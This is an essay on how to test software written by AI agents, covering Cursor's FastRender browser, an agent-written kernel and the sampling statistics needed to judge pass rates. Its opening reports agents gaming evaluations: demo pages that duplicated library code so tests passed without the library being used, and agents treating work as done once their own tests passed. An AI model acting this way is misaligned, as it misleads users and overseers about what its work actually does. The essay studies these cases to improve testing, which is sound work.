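Two runs without the warning both scored 222 overall and passed all 29 tests of column resizing. When the researchers disabled the resizing code in each library, 12 of the 29 tests failed for Claude's, but all 29 still passed for GPT-5.5's because its demo page was using its own resizing code. The researchers repeated the check on all 12 parts that the demo pages had duplicated, and no test result changed. For comparison, they disabled keyboard navigation in two libraries whose demo pages did use it, and 15 of 34 tests failed for one library and 7 for the other.

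GPT-5.5's unused resizing code may work well, but the 29 passes are no evidence either way, and no one will find out until a programmer installs the library. Disabling code to see whether it is used would work on many other programs too. If the PDF company says its agents wrote their own code for drawing text, a tester can disable that code and open a file. If the text still appears, other code is drawing it.

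#### How far the result reaches

Claude handled access to the tests better than GPT-5.5. With the warning, all of Claude's demo pages used the library for all four parts. Without the warning, it duplicated or omitted parts in two of three runs. GPT-5.5 duplicated or omitted parts in every run in which it used the tests, whatever the instructions. But Claude neglected other things that the tests did not measure. In all three runs without access, it included the file needed to package an Angular library and wrote at least ten test files of its own. It included neither in any of its six runs with access.

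These results come from one task, with three runs for each combination of model and condition, using models that their makers have since replaced. A table component also makes the shortcut unusually easy, because the tests need a demo page and the agents write that page themselves. The experiment shows that agents can take the shortcut under fair tests and clear instructions, but it gives no usable estimate of how often they do, and Ma and colleagues leave open how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

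The scores with and without access aren't strictly comparable either. Agents with access worked much longer. Claude's runs took 65 to 221 minutes with access and 17 to 27 without. More important, the researchers scored the six libraries from the runs without access in demo pages they had written themselves, but scored nearly all the others in the agents' own pages. To measure how much of the 222 a customer would get, the researchers would have had to test every library in a page they had written. Their pages can distort a score too. One at first supplied some keyboard navigation that the library lacked, and when the researchers removed it, the library's score fell from 170 to 148.

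### Why agents should still have tests

It still makes sense to let agents see tests. Wang and colleagues tried two of their tasks with different numbers of visible cases, running each version three times and scoring it on the same four hidden cases. With no visible cases, the PDF translators scored 0 and the programs that turn documents into slides averaged 4. With two visible cases, both averaged about 34, so the agents had clearly learned things that carried over to cases they had not seen. Four visible cases did not raise the scores further. The translators averaged 33 and the slide programs 15, though single runs varied widely.

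Scoring a program on the tests it was built against can easily overstate the benefit of showing those tests to the agent. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), in which agents write whole Python projects from a description, reports that showing Claude Sonnet 4.5 all the tests raised its pass rate from 40.2% to 59.4% and the number of fully successful projects from 3 to 18. Because the agent had seen the tests used for scoring, part of the rise may come from code that fits only those tests.

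Adding more tests does not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combine features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points. They suggest that extra tests help when an agent can write the right code but lacks a signal to do so. When the task is too hard, the agent may satisfy the extra tests as narrowly as it did the first ones.

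Newer models need outside checks too. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 successive requests on real software projects. The agents treated a request as finished once their own tests passed, even when hidden tests showed a mistake, and then built the next request on top of it. On average they completed 51% of the chains. This rose to 59% when the researchers told them after each failed request that verification had failed, without identifying the failed test, and allowed one repair. With repairs, however, the share of chains in which something stopped working along the way also rose, by 3 to 9 percentage points.

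It therefore makes sense for developers to give agents the best tests available, as long as they don't present the score on those tests as a measure of how the program handles everything else. Measuring that requires other tests, such as the ones ProgramBench keeps hidden from agents throughout development.

Hidden tests sometimes confirm the visible score. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three web services (documents and payments, room bookings, and equipment loans) five times each. All 15 programs passed every hidden test. The services were small and their specifications precise, which is far from the case for a browser or a compiler, but the result is a reason not to assume that a high visible score hides a poor program. In a pilot with 20 short programming tasks, only one program failed a hidden test, and it failed because the test required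 behaviour that the task description had left open, so the test made the program look worse than it was.

### Blind spots that hidden tests share

Keeping tests hidden prevents agents from fitting a program to them, but it doesn't fix gaps or mistakes in the tests. As Sion and April point out, if an agent misreads a specification and then writes both the code and the tests, the code will pass even though both are wrong. Hidden tests can repeat the misreading if the same agent wrote them. Even an agent that reads the specification correctly tends to test only what it thought of. Sion and April planted 46 faults in versions of their three services, and the building agent's own tests caught 85% of them on average. A second copy of the same model, which started fresh from the specification and looked at the code only later, wrote tests that caught 95%. Tests by a model from another company caught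 85%, no more than the building agent's own.

Public test suites also have gaps of this kind. Zhao and colleagues found that Claude's C compiler accepts many invalid programs. A standard suite for C compilers cannot detect this fault because it contains only valid programs. Even if Carlini had kept a random half of that suite hidden, the compiler could have scored equally well on both halves and still had the fault.

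The PDF company would be in the same position if it had made all 2,000 of its test files with one office program. Neither half would contain a scanned page, a form from a government website or a file with wrongly labelled fonts. The viewer could pass 99% of both the visible and the hidden tests, yet fail on a large share of the files people send each other. To discover this, the company would have to test the viewer on files from a source that neither it nor its agents had influenced, such as Digital Corpora's collection.

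## First checks: Cursor's browser and its public code

Comparing a new browser with an established one on hundreds of pages that its makers did not choose can take days. That effort is wasted if the browser doesn't even start, so it makes sense for a tester to ask five cheaper questions first, roughly in this order:

1. Is there a fixed version to test? If the maker labels one exact state of the code, everybody can test the same program.
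2. Does it build from the published instructions? *Building* a program means compiling its source code and joining the results into something that runs.
3. Does it handle a trivial input? For a browser, this could be a page with one line of text.
4. Which parts did the agents borrow from existing software?
5. How much did people repair by hand?

The first question takes a minute, and the next two perhaps an hour. The last two can take much longer, because a tester has to read the code and its history and may still need answers from the maker. Cursor's browser, FastRender, is a good example because outsiders raised all these questions soon after Cursor announced it in January 2026.

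### What Cursor announced

On 14 January, Lin wrote that agents had worked for close to a week on "building a web browser from scratch" and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. He linked to the code and showed a short video of the browser. He said it "might seem like a simple screenshot" but that the task was extremely difficult. He did not say how to build the browser from the code or which version of the code was used in the video.

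*Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, was more cautious, writing on X that the browser "kind of works". His post drew over 6 million views. nindalf, a user of the programming forum Hacker News, quotes him as also making a bolder claim, that the rendering engine was "from-scratch in Rust". Truell's list of its parts included the code that reads HTML and "a custom JS VM", an engine that runs the JavaScript code in web pages.

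Truell put the size at over 3 million lines, about three times Lin's figure. In *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, Buntz (2026) gives a count of 3.16 million lines of Rust, which includes other people's libraries, test files and the agents' own notes. Line count is a poor measure of what agents achieved in any case, since a program can be long because it does a lot or because it contains repeated code.

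### Did it build?

Two days after the announcement, a pseudonymous programmer, embedding-shapes, tried to compile the public code. The attempt stopped with 34 errors and 94 warnings, according to *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026). The programmer then checked the last 100 *commits*, the saved changes that make up a project's history, and could not find one that compiled cleanly. Cursor had not labelled any version as working. embedding-shapes proposed that the browser should at least compile and display a trivial HTML file, a much lower bar than rivalling Chrome.

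This was a fair check, and it showed that a stranger who downloaded the code that day could not run the browser. But embedding-shapes also suggested that FastRender had never built successfully, and 100 of the project's nearly 30,000 commits are too few to support that. Lin wrote in a later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, that the agents made about 1,000 commits an hour at their peak, so 100 commits could cover as little as six minutes of work. Neighbouring commits also tend to fail together, because an error stays in the code until somebody fixes it.

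The number of errors also doesn't measure how much of the program was wrong. One renamed function can cause an error in every place that uses it, and a single error is enough to stop a build. The agents probably did try to compile their work, although embedding-shapes guessed that they never had. Lin describes hundreds of agents compiling at once and overloading the machine's disk.

Cursor deliberately let agents commit code that contained errors and relied on other agents to fix them soon afterwards. Lin reports that when Cursor had required every commit to be correct, one small mistake could halt the whole system, because many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. He says that under the looser rule the number of errors stayed small and steady, though the code was "perhaps rarely completely clean", which fits what embedding-shapes found.

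The policy may well be sensible while agents are working, but it doesn't explain why Cursor published a version that nobody could build. Lin concludes that such a project needs a "green" branch, a separate copy of the code in which an agent regularly fixes the remaining errors before release. With one, outsiders could have answered the first two questions in minutes.

Cursor soon repaired the public code. Lin, posting on Hacker News as wilsonzlin, said he had merged a newer snapshot that fixed the build problems. The project's page, *FastRender* by wilsonzlin, gained build instructions and a warning that the code "may not be in a stable state". Lin's critics had been right about the version they tested, but their verdict no longer held for the code available a week later.

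### Opening web pages

The programmer Simon Willison followed the new instructions on a Mac and got a working browser window. He reports that on Google's home page, the buttons had the wrong style and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. On his own blog, a closing quotation mark appeared several times instead of once. Both pages were legible and looked mostly correct, and he found the result very impressive.

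The browser worked on two pages from real websites, a much harder test than the trivial HTML file that embedding-shapes had asked for, but two pages are too few to tell how often it worked. Willison's blog is also an easy page to display because it is mostly text.

In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Willison and Lin then opened three more pages: FastRender's own GitHub page, Wikipedia and CNN. Willison calls all three usable, "if a little slow to display". Buntz noticed black boxes in place of some pictures. The interview is a demo rather than a spot check, since Lin took part, and the choice of pages had to allow for a large gap in the browser, which was running without JavaScript. Lin said the agents had disabled it while they were still working on the engine.

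A Hacker News user, nindalf, had already found signs of this. nindalf challenged Lin to open Acid3, a public test page that relies on JavaScript, and another user posted the result from two versions of FastRender. nindalf concluded that neither version was running scripts. Truell's announcement had listed a JavaScript engine among the browser's parts, and readers could easily have assumed that it worked. Without JavaScript, menus and forms on many modern sites do nothing, or the page doesn't appear at all.

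A program that fails on a simple input may still be useful. Claude's C compiler can build the Linux kernel, but it failed on the first small program that some outsiders gave it. Testers should look for the cause of such a failure before judging the rest of the program.

### What "from scratch" covered

A Rust project normally has a file that lists the outside libraries it uses, so borrowed parts take seconds to find. In FastRender's file, nindalf found HTML and CSS parsers from Servo, an existing browser engine, and a link to QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine. (CSS describes how a page should look.) On this basis, nindalf called FastRender "just servo" with extra steps.

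But such a file doesn't reveal how much of the work each library does. People who looked at the code itself came to a different view:

- A commenter who replied to wilsonzlin said that FastRender used Servo's code only to split HTML into pieces, match CSS rules to parts of the page and supply some low-level structures.
- The developer of Taffy, a library that works out where things go on a page, confirmed in the discussion that nindalf started that FastRender used his code for flexbox and grid, two layout methods common on modern sites. The code for older layout methods seemed to him to be custom. It looked similar to Servo's but not the same, though he had not compared them closely.
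- Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, agreed in a reply to wilsonzlin that the agents had done more than connect existing libraries, and said they had not copied an existing browser either. He has no reason to flatter FastRender, since he thinks its design is terrible.

Willison argued that the obvious display faults also proved the agents had not simply wrapped an existing engine. This is weaker evidence, because a good engine can also produce faults when connected badly. A better test would be to disable each borrowed library in turn and reload the same pages, much as the Microsoft researchers did with the agents' table components.

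The charge that FastRender merely wrapped Servo therefore looks wrong, but so does the claim that it was built "from scratch" in the ordinary sense. Truell had listed HTML parsing among the parts built from scratch, but FastRender used Servo's code for at least some of it. Lin denied that the JavaScript engine was QuickJS and said that the agents were developing their own. However, wilsonzlin also explained that this engine lived in a copy of his personal JavaScript parser project, so the agents had started from existing code. A reader who skimmed the code found both engines in it. Lin later told Willison that an agent had added QuickJS as a stopgap because other agents had not finished the proper engine. Neither engine affected the pages in the interview, because scripts were switched off.

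Lin told the agents to build the browser from scratch but never specified which parts they had to write themselves, so they had not broken any detailed rule. Rašić, by contrast, banned finished browser engines from the start. In a later run, Lin named the libraries that agents must not use, and he says this corrected the problem. Under the username wilsonzlin, he proposed a standard for such projects: a library is acceptable if other major browsers use it too. That would allow Skia, which draws shapes, and HarfBuzz, which arranges letters. It would probably rule out Taffy, although Servo uses it for grid layouts.

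The standard is reasonable, but Lin proposed it only after people had objected. It would have been more useful in the announcement, next to a list of the borrowed parts. Buntz reports that in April, after the corrections, Cursor's chief operating officer was still using the original wording, telling an audience about a "browser from scratch" that could display google.com, though he mentioned that it had many bugs.

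### Who repaired the code?

When Lin announced that the build errors were gone, a user asked him whether the fix came from an agent working alone, an agent he had directed, or a person. The answer matters because Cursor presented the browser as the work of agents that ran without help. If a person had to fix the code, the agents were less capable than the announcement implied.

Other users searched the project's history. One found a fix that Cursor's agent had at least helped make. The programmer who did the original check noticed that the recent fixes came from several usernames. One of these, "Ubuntu", appeared only twice, while "root" appeared over 3,700 times. People who log in to a rented Amazon server usually do so as "Ubuntu", so a person may have made those changes, or an agent may have run on a machine with different settings. Usernames are weak evidence either way, because people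 and agents can save changes under any name.

In the interview with Willison, Lin said that Cursor could not steer a run once it had started, only stop it. That leaves open what happened between runs or during the January repair. Lin also said that the week-long run made "the vast majority" of the commits, so people may have made some. Cursor could probably settle the question, since it kept a timestamped log of every agent's messages and commands. Outsiders would need the part of the log that covers the repair.

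People at Cursor also revised the agents' instructions during the project, for instance after finding that agents told only to implement the web standards spent their time on obscure features. The project took longer than the announcement's "close to a week" might suggest. Lin started it on his own in November, and the official research lasted about three weeks.

### A thousand agents or one

Lin mainly replied to his critics that Cursor had never meant to make a usable browser. He told Willison that the goal was to study how many agents could work together, with the browser as "just the research example or objective". Up to about 2,000 agents ran at once.

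This is a good answer to the complaint that FastRender is worse than Chrome. But the first checks still matter, because agents that produce a million lines of code have coordinated well only if the code works when combined. The version that Willison built is therefore much better evidence for Lin's claim than the one that failed to compile.

A browser that can display a few pages may not need so many agents. Later in January, the critic who had tried to compile FastRender built a browser too. Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that it took three days, one agent and 20,000 lines of Rust, about an eightieth of the 1.6 million lines he gives for FastRender. It used no outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the computer's operating system to handle images and draw text. The critic also published a compiled program of about one megabyte, so people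 could try the browser without compiling it themselves.

Willison opened his blog in this browser as well. Everything was in the right place, and the only fault he mentions is a missing picture. The small project did about as well as the huge one on the one page he tried in both browsers.

One page is not enough to rank the two browsers. The critic guided the agent throughout, whereas Cursor wanted to see what agents could do when left alone. FastRender's agents were also working on many things that a picture of a blog can't show, including the JavaScript engine. Still, the comparison undermines the idea that only a very large team of agents could produce a picture of a mostly correct web page. Willison had expected the task to need millions of lines of code and an elaborate harness, but he changed his mind.

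### Tests that nobody has published

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a systematic test of FastRender, either on a sample of real web pages or on the Web Platform Tests. The closest thing to a thorough outside study examined the code without testing how the browser displays pages. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rates its maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of the systems the company sees, and estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built program. The company sells the tool that produced these scores. The scores are evidence of how hard it would be to develop FastRender further, but a browser with messy code can still display a page correctly.

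Terzian, writing as polyglotfacto, also sees a future problem in FastRender's design. A browser handles a page's events as a series of tasks, and after each task it must run certain small jobs that scripts have left waiting. The HTML standard counts redrawing the page as one of these tasks, but FastRender's design document treats it as something separate. Scripts could then run in an order that websites don't expect, a fault that no demo with JavaScript switched off could have exposed.

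Terzian concludes that the design could never support a real browser engine, which is harder to check because it is a prediction. But Lin concedes that the first simple version, without JavaScript, had a structure "unfit to evolve into a full browser", which he blames on his instructions.

Other browser projects make their progress easier to follow. Ladybird (2025) reported 1,773,799 passing subtests for February 2025, compared that with other browsers' figures, and marked the 90% pass rate that Apple requires of alternative browser engines on iPhones. The same test suite would understate what FastRender can do if JavaScript were still off, because most of the tests use scripts to report their results. A tester could avoid this by using only the tests that compare images of pages.

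Researchers can also publish such results with the agents' work from the start. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes a program, written by agents for $36 in model charges, that draws graphics for WebGL, the standard for 3D graphics in web pages. The researchers identify the exact version they tested and list all the test pages, 835 for the first edition of WebGL and 1,184 for the second. They confirmed that the agents' program was active on every page, to guard against the browser's own graphics code drawing the page unnoticed. Two of the 835 pages did not pass, and the researchers found matching failures in ordinary browsers. They also report that one update fixed 39 pages and broke five others. The test suite is public, so the agents may have written the program to pass it, but readers know exactly what the score covers.

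### A kernel with a list of its limits

A maker without a large test suite can still help readers by describing what the program can't do. *Fable 5 wrote a Windows kernel in 38 minutes* (Suiche, 2026) does this for the core of an operating system, which sounds even more impressive than a browser. An agent narrates the post. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 5,100 lines of Rust, organised like the Windows kernel, and the program started in an emulator and passed all of its self-tests.

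According to the post, the kernel still could not load or run any outside program at the 38-minute mark, though the title alone might suggest that it ran Windows programs by then. Its parts existed only to run its own tests, which the same model had written. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on it for eight days. By the end, three small, unmodified Microsoft programs, including one that sorts text, ran to completion. The Windows command prompt started and closed but could not carry out arbitrary commands.

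The three Microsoft programs are better evidence than the self-tests because neither the agents nor Suiche wrote them. They are still a demo, and the post doesn't mention how many other programs Suiche tried. It doesn't link to the code either, so readers can't build the kernel and test a fourth program. But Suiche doesn't ask readers to trust the kernel, and describes it as "a booting artifact of unknown correctness". Some of the worst kernel faults appear only when two operations overlap in a particular order, so a kernel with such faults can start normally and pass its tests many times before one causes a crash.

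## Drawing a sample of real targets and reading the result

Nobody needs the maker's help to measure how often a browser, a compiler or a PDF viewer works. A tester needs a copy that runs, a list of targets and a few days at most. The steps are much the same for all such programs:

1. Write down the claim in words that a result could contradict.
2. Define the target population that the claim covers.
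3. Find a list of that population, or the closest one available.
4. Divide the list into groups by kind and difficulty.
5. Decide how many targets to test, and draw them at random within each group.
6. Decide what counts as a pass before looking at any result.
7. Run a trusted program on the same targets.
8. Publish the sample and every result, including the failures.

### Choosing the list

"The browser works on most websites" could mean the sites people use most or all sites that exist, and testing each claim requires a different list of sites. For popular sites, a tester can use the Chrome User Experience Report, a public Google dataset that sorts sites into broad bands by how often Chrome users load them. *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web* (Ruth, Fass and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research that found this dataset more accurate than other public rankings. For the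 wider web, a tester can use Common Crawl, a free archive of billions of pages. A compiler tester can draw from the packages of a Linux distribution such as Debian, and an emulator tester from a catalogue of the console's games.

Most researchers take their sample from the top of a ranked list, which is easier than drawing from all of it. Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026), in *You Get What You Sample*, reviewed 107 web security studies that sampled websites, and 87 of them took the most popular sites. To find out how this affects results, they looked for security faults on the 500,000 most popular domains and on 24.8 million sites from Common Crawl. When they used the top sites to estimate the share of faulty sites on a longer ranked list, the estimate was off by up to 10.6 percentage points, and adding more top sites did not reliably fix it. Random samples from the full list of 500,000 were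 typically off by less than 0.3 points.

Even a random sample from the popular list underestimated the share of sites with security faults on the wider web by about 30%, however large the sample was. The error could run the other way for display faults, since a browser could easily do better on obscure sites than on popular ones. But a tester who draws from the wrong list will still get a skewed result, and a bigger sample won't correct it.

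Dead domains probably explain part of that 30%. About 13% of the 500,000 domains had no working address, and Zhang and colleagues count these as sites without faults in the percentages they report. By their counts, 39% of the full list had a fault, compared with 55% of the Common Crawl sites. Excluding the dead domains raises the 39% to 45%, which closes about a third of the gap. Someone testing a browser would run into dead sites too. She can draw spare sites at the start and use them, in order, to replace any site that an established browser can't open either.

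### Groups, random draws and the pass criterion

A simple random draw can miss a small group. If 5% of the PDF files on the web are forms, a random sample of 30 files has a 21% chance of containing no forms. *Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) recommends asking a field expert which characteristics are likely to affect the program, finding each resulting group's share of the population, and then drawing at random within every group. For the PDF viewer, the groups could be scanned pages, forms, and ordinary text documents in Latin and other scripts.

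The tester should draw the sample by computer and publish the *seed*, the starting number that determines which targets the computer picks, so that other people can repeat the draw. If she also announces the seed before testing, nobody has to wonder whether she drew several samples and kept the one she liked.

The pass criterion can change the result as much as the sample does. A document viewer might open 95% of files without crashing, show every word in 80% of them and match an established viewer almost exactly in 60%. Any of these is a reasonable criterion, but a tester who chooses one after seeing the pages may excuse a misplaced logo in a program she likes and count it as a failure in one she doesn't. The criterion should include a time limit, because a page that takes five minutes to appear is useless to most people.

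For compilers, the obvious criterion is whether a package builds. Shape of Code's *Finding links between gcc source code and the C Standard* (2025) calls the ability to turn much of the world's public source code into working programs "an effective measure of compiler correctness". But a successful build isn't enough, because a compiler can silently produce a program that behaves wrongly, and the package's own tests may not reveal the error. Shape of Code describes an experiment in which researchers built 309 Debian packages to study 45 known bugs in LLVM, a widely used compiler. The bugs changed the finished program in about 700 cases, but the packages' tests failed in only two. Many of the changes may have been harmless in normal use, but a tester who cares about silent errors should run the finished programs on real data and compare the output with that of the same programs built by a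 trusted compiler.

The trusted program also gives a baseline. If an established viewer fails on 3% of the sampled files, nobody should expect a new one to succeed on all of them. For web pages, the tester should run both browsers at about the same time, since a news site can look different an hour later. She may still mistake a failure for a success on some targets, or the reverse.

### How Rust's developers test on public packages

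Rust Project's *Crater* describes a tool for this kind of test. It compiles the packages on crates.io, the main public archive of Rust code, and runs their tests. Rust's developers use it mainly to find out whether a new version of the compiler breaks code that worked before. Crater tries every package with both the old and the new version, so a package that was already broken doesn't count against the new one.

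According to the Rust Project's *Bot usage*, a developer can run Crater on every package it knows, the most downloaded ones, a random sample of any size, or a handwritten list. The developer also chooses in advance how strict the test is, from checking the code for errors without building it, to building it, to building it and running its tests. Such runs are slow but practical, and a log from the Rust Project (2026) shows that an error-checking run for a test version of Rust 1.95 took just under two days in April 2026. For routine changes, the developers use a smaller tool that tests a few chosen projects, including the browser engine Servo, according to the Rust Project's *Ecosystem testing*.

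The Crater documentation lists gaps that remain even in a run on every package. Many companies never publish their code, so Crater can't test it. Crater runs only on Linux and one family of processors, so it can miss problems on Windows. It also skips many packages, some because they need a network connection and others because their test results vary between runs. The documentation warns developers that a successful run doesn't guarantee that nothing will break.

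Someone testing an agent-written C compiler could copy this design, with GCC in place of the old version and the agents' compiler in place of the new one. She would draw a few hundred Debian packages written in C, drop those that GCC can't build on her machine, and report what share of the rest the agents' compiler can build.

### Counting sites or counting visits

A tester can count each website once, which gives Google's search page the same weight as a village choir's home page, or weight sites by use, which gives the choir's page almost no weight. Software engineers call the pattern of real use an *operational profile*, which *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) defines as a probability distribution over a program's inputs that reflects how often each is expected in actual operation.

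The choice matters a great deal for browsers because people spend much of their time on a few sites. Ruth and colleagues analysed data from several hundred million Chrome users who had agreed to share it. On Windows computers in early 2022, a single site accounted for 17% of page loads, the top 100 for just under 40%, the top 10,000 for about 70% and the top million for over 95%. Xavier's *The Web Unpacked* found a similar concentration in different data, with 116 domains receiving about a third of all web traffic.

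Suppose a tester wants to measure how well two browsers work on the million most popular sites. She splits the sites into the top 10,000 and the remaining 990,000, and draws 50 at random from each group. The first browser handles big companies' complicated pages well but fails on many small, old-fashioned sites, and the second does the opposite.

To combine the groups, she multiplies each group's pass rate by that group's share of the population and adds the results. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same formula for failure rates. If she counts sites, the popular group's share is 1% and the other group's is 99%. If she counts visits, the shares are about 74% and 26%, because the top 10,000 sites receive roughly 70 of every 95 visits to the top million, according to data from Ruth and colleagues. For the first browser, the pass rate by site is 0.01 × 90% + 0.99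 × 30%, or about 31%, and the pass rate by visit is 0.74 × 90% + 0.26 × 30%, or about 74%.

| | Passes among the top 10,000 sites | Passes among the other 990,000 | Pass rate by site | Pass rate by visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First browser | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 31% | 74% |
| Second browser | 15 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 89% | 46% |

The first browser fails on most sites but handles most visits, while the second works on most sites but fails on most visits. Each maker could truthfully announce the better of its two figures. If the tester added up the passes, both browsers would score 60 out of 100, which doesn't match the share of sites or the share of visits that either browser handles.

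The estimate by visit is rough because it treats all of the top 10,000 sites as equally popular, although one of them receives about a quarter of the group's visits. If the browser fails on that site, a random sample of the group will probably give a pass rate by visit far above the true one. A better plan is to test all of the top 100 sites, weight each by its own traffic if the figures are available, and draw at random only from the rest.

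The tester also has to decide which users the sample should represent. Ruth and colleagues found that more than half of the sites that ranked in the top 1,000 in at least one country did not reach the top 10,000 in any other. A browser could do well on a worldwide sample and still fail on the sites that people in Brazil need for banking and taxes.

The rate by visit is usually more useful to someone deciding whether to switch browsers. The rate by site is better for judging how much of the web's technology the agents have covered, and it matters to the owners of small sites. Both rates come from the same results, so publishing both takes no extra testing.

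### Reading 21 successes out of 30

Suppose a tester draws 30 files at random from Digital Corpora's collection, and the company's viewer opens 21 of them correctly. The pass rate in the sample is 70%, but she wants to know the rate for all 7.9 million files. For tests of AI systems, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, similarly distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on the questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the broader set of similar questions.

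A random sample lets her calculate a *confidence interval*, the range of true pass rates that fit well with her result. For small samples, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend two kinds of interval, one of which is the Wilson interval. Its formula, as given in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

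Here p is the pass rate in the sample, n is the number of files, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.7 and n = 30, z² is about 3.84, and the calculation goes as follows:

- The middle term, p + z²/2n, is 0.7 + 0.064 = 0.764.
- The term after the ± sign is 1.96 × √(0.0070 + 0.0011) = 0.176.
- The divisor, 1 + z²/n, is 1.128.
- The limits are (0.764 − 0.176)/1.128 = 0.52 and (0.764 + 0.176)/1.128 = 0.83.

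The viewer therefore probably opens between 52% and 83% of the files in the collection. If many testers each drew their own 30 files and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The sample is too small to show whether the viewer opens 55% of the files or 80%, but it is strong evidence against a claim that it opens 95%.

Many textbooks teach a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 21 of 30 it gives 54% to 86%, which is close to the Wilson interval. It becomes unreliable when nearly all the targets pass or nearly all fail. If all 30 files open, the simple interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that the viewer never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested both formulas on simulated results with known true rates. Even with 100 questions, the simple formula's "95%" intervals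 contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson intervals came much closer to their stated level, including in small samples.

A tester needs about four times as many files to halve the width of the interval. If 84 of 120 files open, the rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to between 61% and 77%. The size of the collection has almost no effect on the interval's width, so a random sample of 120 files is about as informative for a collection of 7.9 million files as for one of 100,000.

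A tester who doesn't know how many files she needs can start small and add more, as long as she decides in advance when to stop. Zhang and colleagues propose testing 2% of the list, then doubling the sample until the estimate stops changing much and its interval is narrow enough. They simulated this 1,000 times for each of several security faults. For the more common faults, at least 98% of the final estimates were within 5% of the true rate (between 19% and 21% for a true rate of 20%). Two per cent of Digital Corpora's collection would be about 158,000 files, so a person checking PDF pages by eye would have to start with a much smaller sample and accept a wider interval.

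The same uncertainty applies within groups. In the browser example, the first browser's pass rate of 31% by site depends almost entirely on the 50 less popular sites. With 15 passes out of 50, the Wilson interval is 19% to 44%, and drawing more popular sites would barely narrow the range.

### When every file opens

If all 30 files open, the viewer may still fail on up to about 10% of the collection. This estimate comes from the *rule of three*, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit for the failure rate at about 3/n when n random files all open. If a share f of the collection fails, the chance that all n files open is (1 − f)^n. That chance is about 5% when f is 3/n, and even smaller at higher failure rates. For 30 files, the exact limit is 9.5%.

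The rule is popular in medicine, where seeing no failures can be dangerously reassuring. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet seen a serious complication in a series of more than 30 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not occur in their trials.

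The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit for 30 successes, about 11%, because it allows for errors in both directions, while the rule of three covers only how high the failure rate could be. Strong claims need many files under either method. To support a claim that the viewer opens at least 99% of the collection, a tester would need about 300 successes in a row, and if even one file failed, the tester would have to test more.

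Refuting a strong claim takes far fewer files. If 20% of files fail, the chance that ten random files include at least one failure is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The table gives the chance for other failure rates and sample sizes.

| Share of all files that fail | Chance of at least one failure in 10 files | In 30 files | In 100 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

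A journalist with ten random files therefore has a good chance of catching a viewer that fails on one file in five. A single failure disproves the claim that the viewer opens every file, but it is only weak evidence against a claim of 99%, since a viewer that good would still fail at least once in ten files about 10% of the time. It would fail on two or more only about 0.4% of the time, so two failures would make the company's 99% claim very hard to believe.

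This only works if the ten files are random, and files from the journalist's own computer are not.

### Shared causes

The nine files that failed in the sample of 30 may all have failed for the same reason, such as a missing compression method, so one repair could fix them all. Similarly, changing the name by which the Ladybird browser identified itself was enough to make modern versions of several major sites appear. The viewer's interval of 52% to 83% is still right for the version she tested, because she drew each file separately from the whole collection, but it would no longer apply after such a repair.

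It therefore helps to report the causes of failures as well as the rate. The Rust Project's *Triaging Crater Runs* tells developers to group broken packages by cause and file one report for each group. It also advises them to read the logs before blaming the compiler. The new compiler is usually the cause when a package no longer compiles, but usually not when only the package's tests fail.

Drawing targets in clumps distorts the interval because results within a clump can share a cause. Suppose a tester picks three websites at random and takes ten PDF files from each. Files from one site often come from the same software, so they tend to pass or fail together. If they always did, she would have only three independent results, and an interval calculated for 30 would be far too narrow. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how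 language models play strategic games, many trials shared the same game and prompt. Accounting for this made the intervals for individual models about four times as wide (median 4.1).

Statisticians have corrections for clumped samples, but Bowyer and colleagues found that a standard one still gave unreliable confidence intervals when the sample was small. The simplest solution is to avoid clumps by taking one file from each of 30 sites, or one page from each when testing a browser.

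### Testers who look for failures

Many people who test a new program want to break it, so they open the strangest files they have and are more likely to post the ones that fail. Their reports are very useful to the maker, but the share of failures in them is almost useless for estimating the pass rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* calls the search for faults *directed* testing, in contrast to *operational* testing, which draws inputs according to real use. Programs that generate random code to expose compiler bugs also do mainly directed testing, since the code they write differs from what people write.

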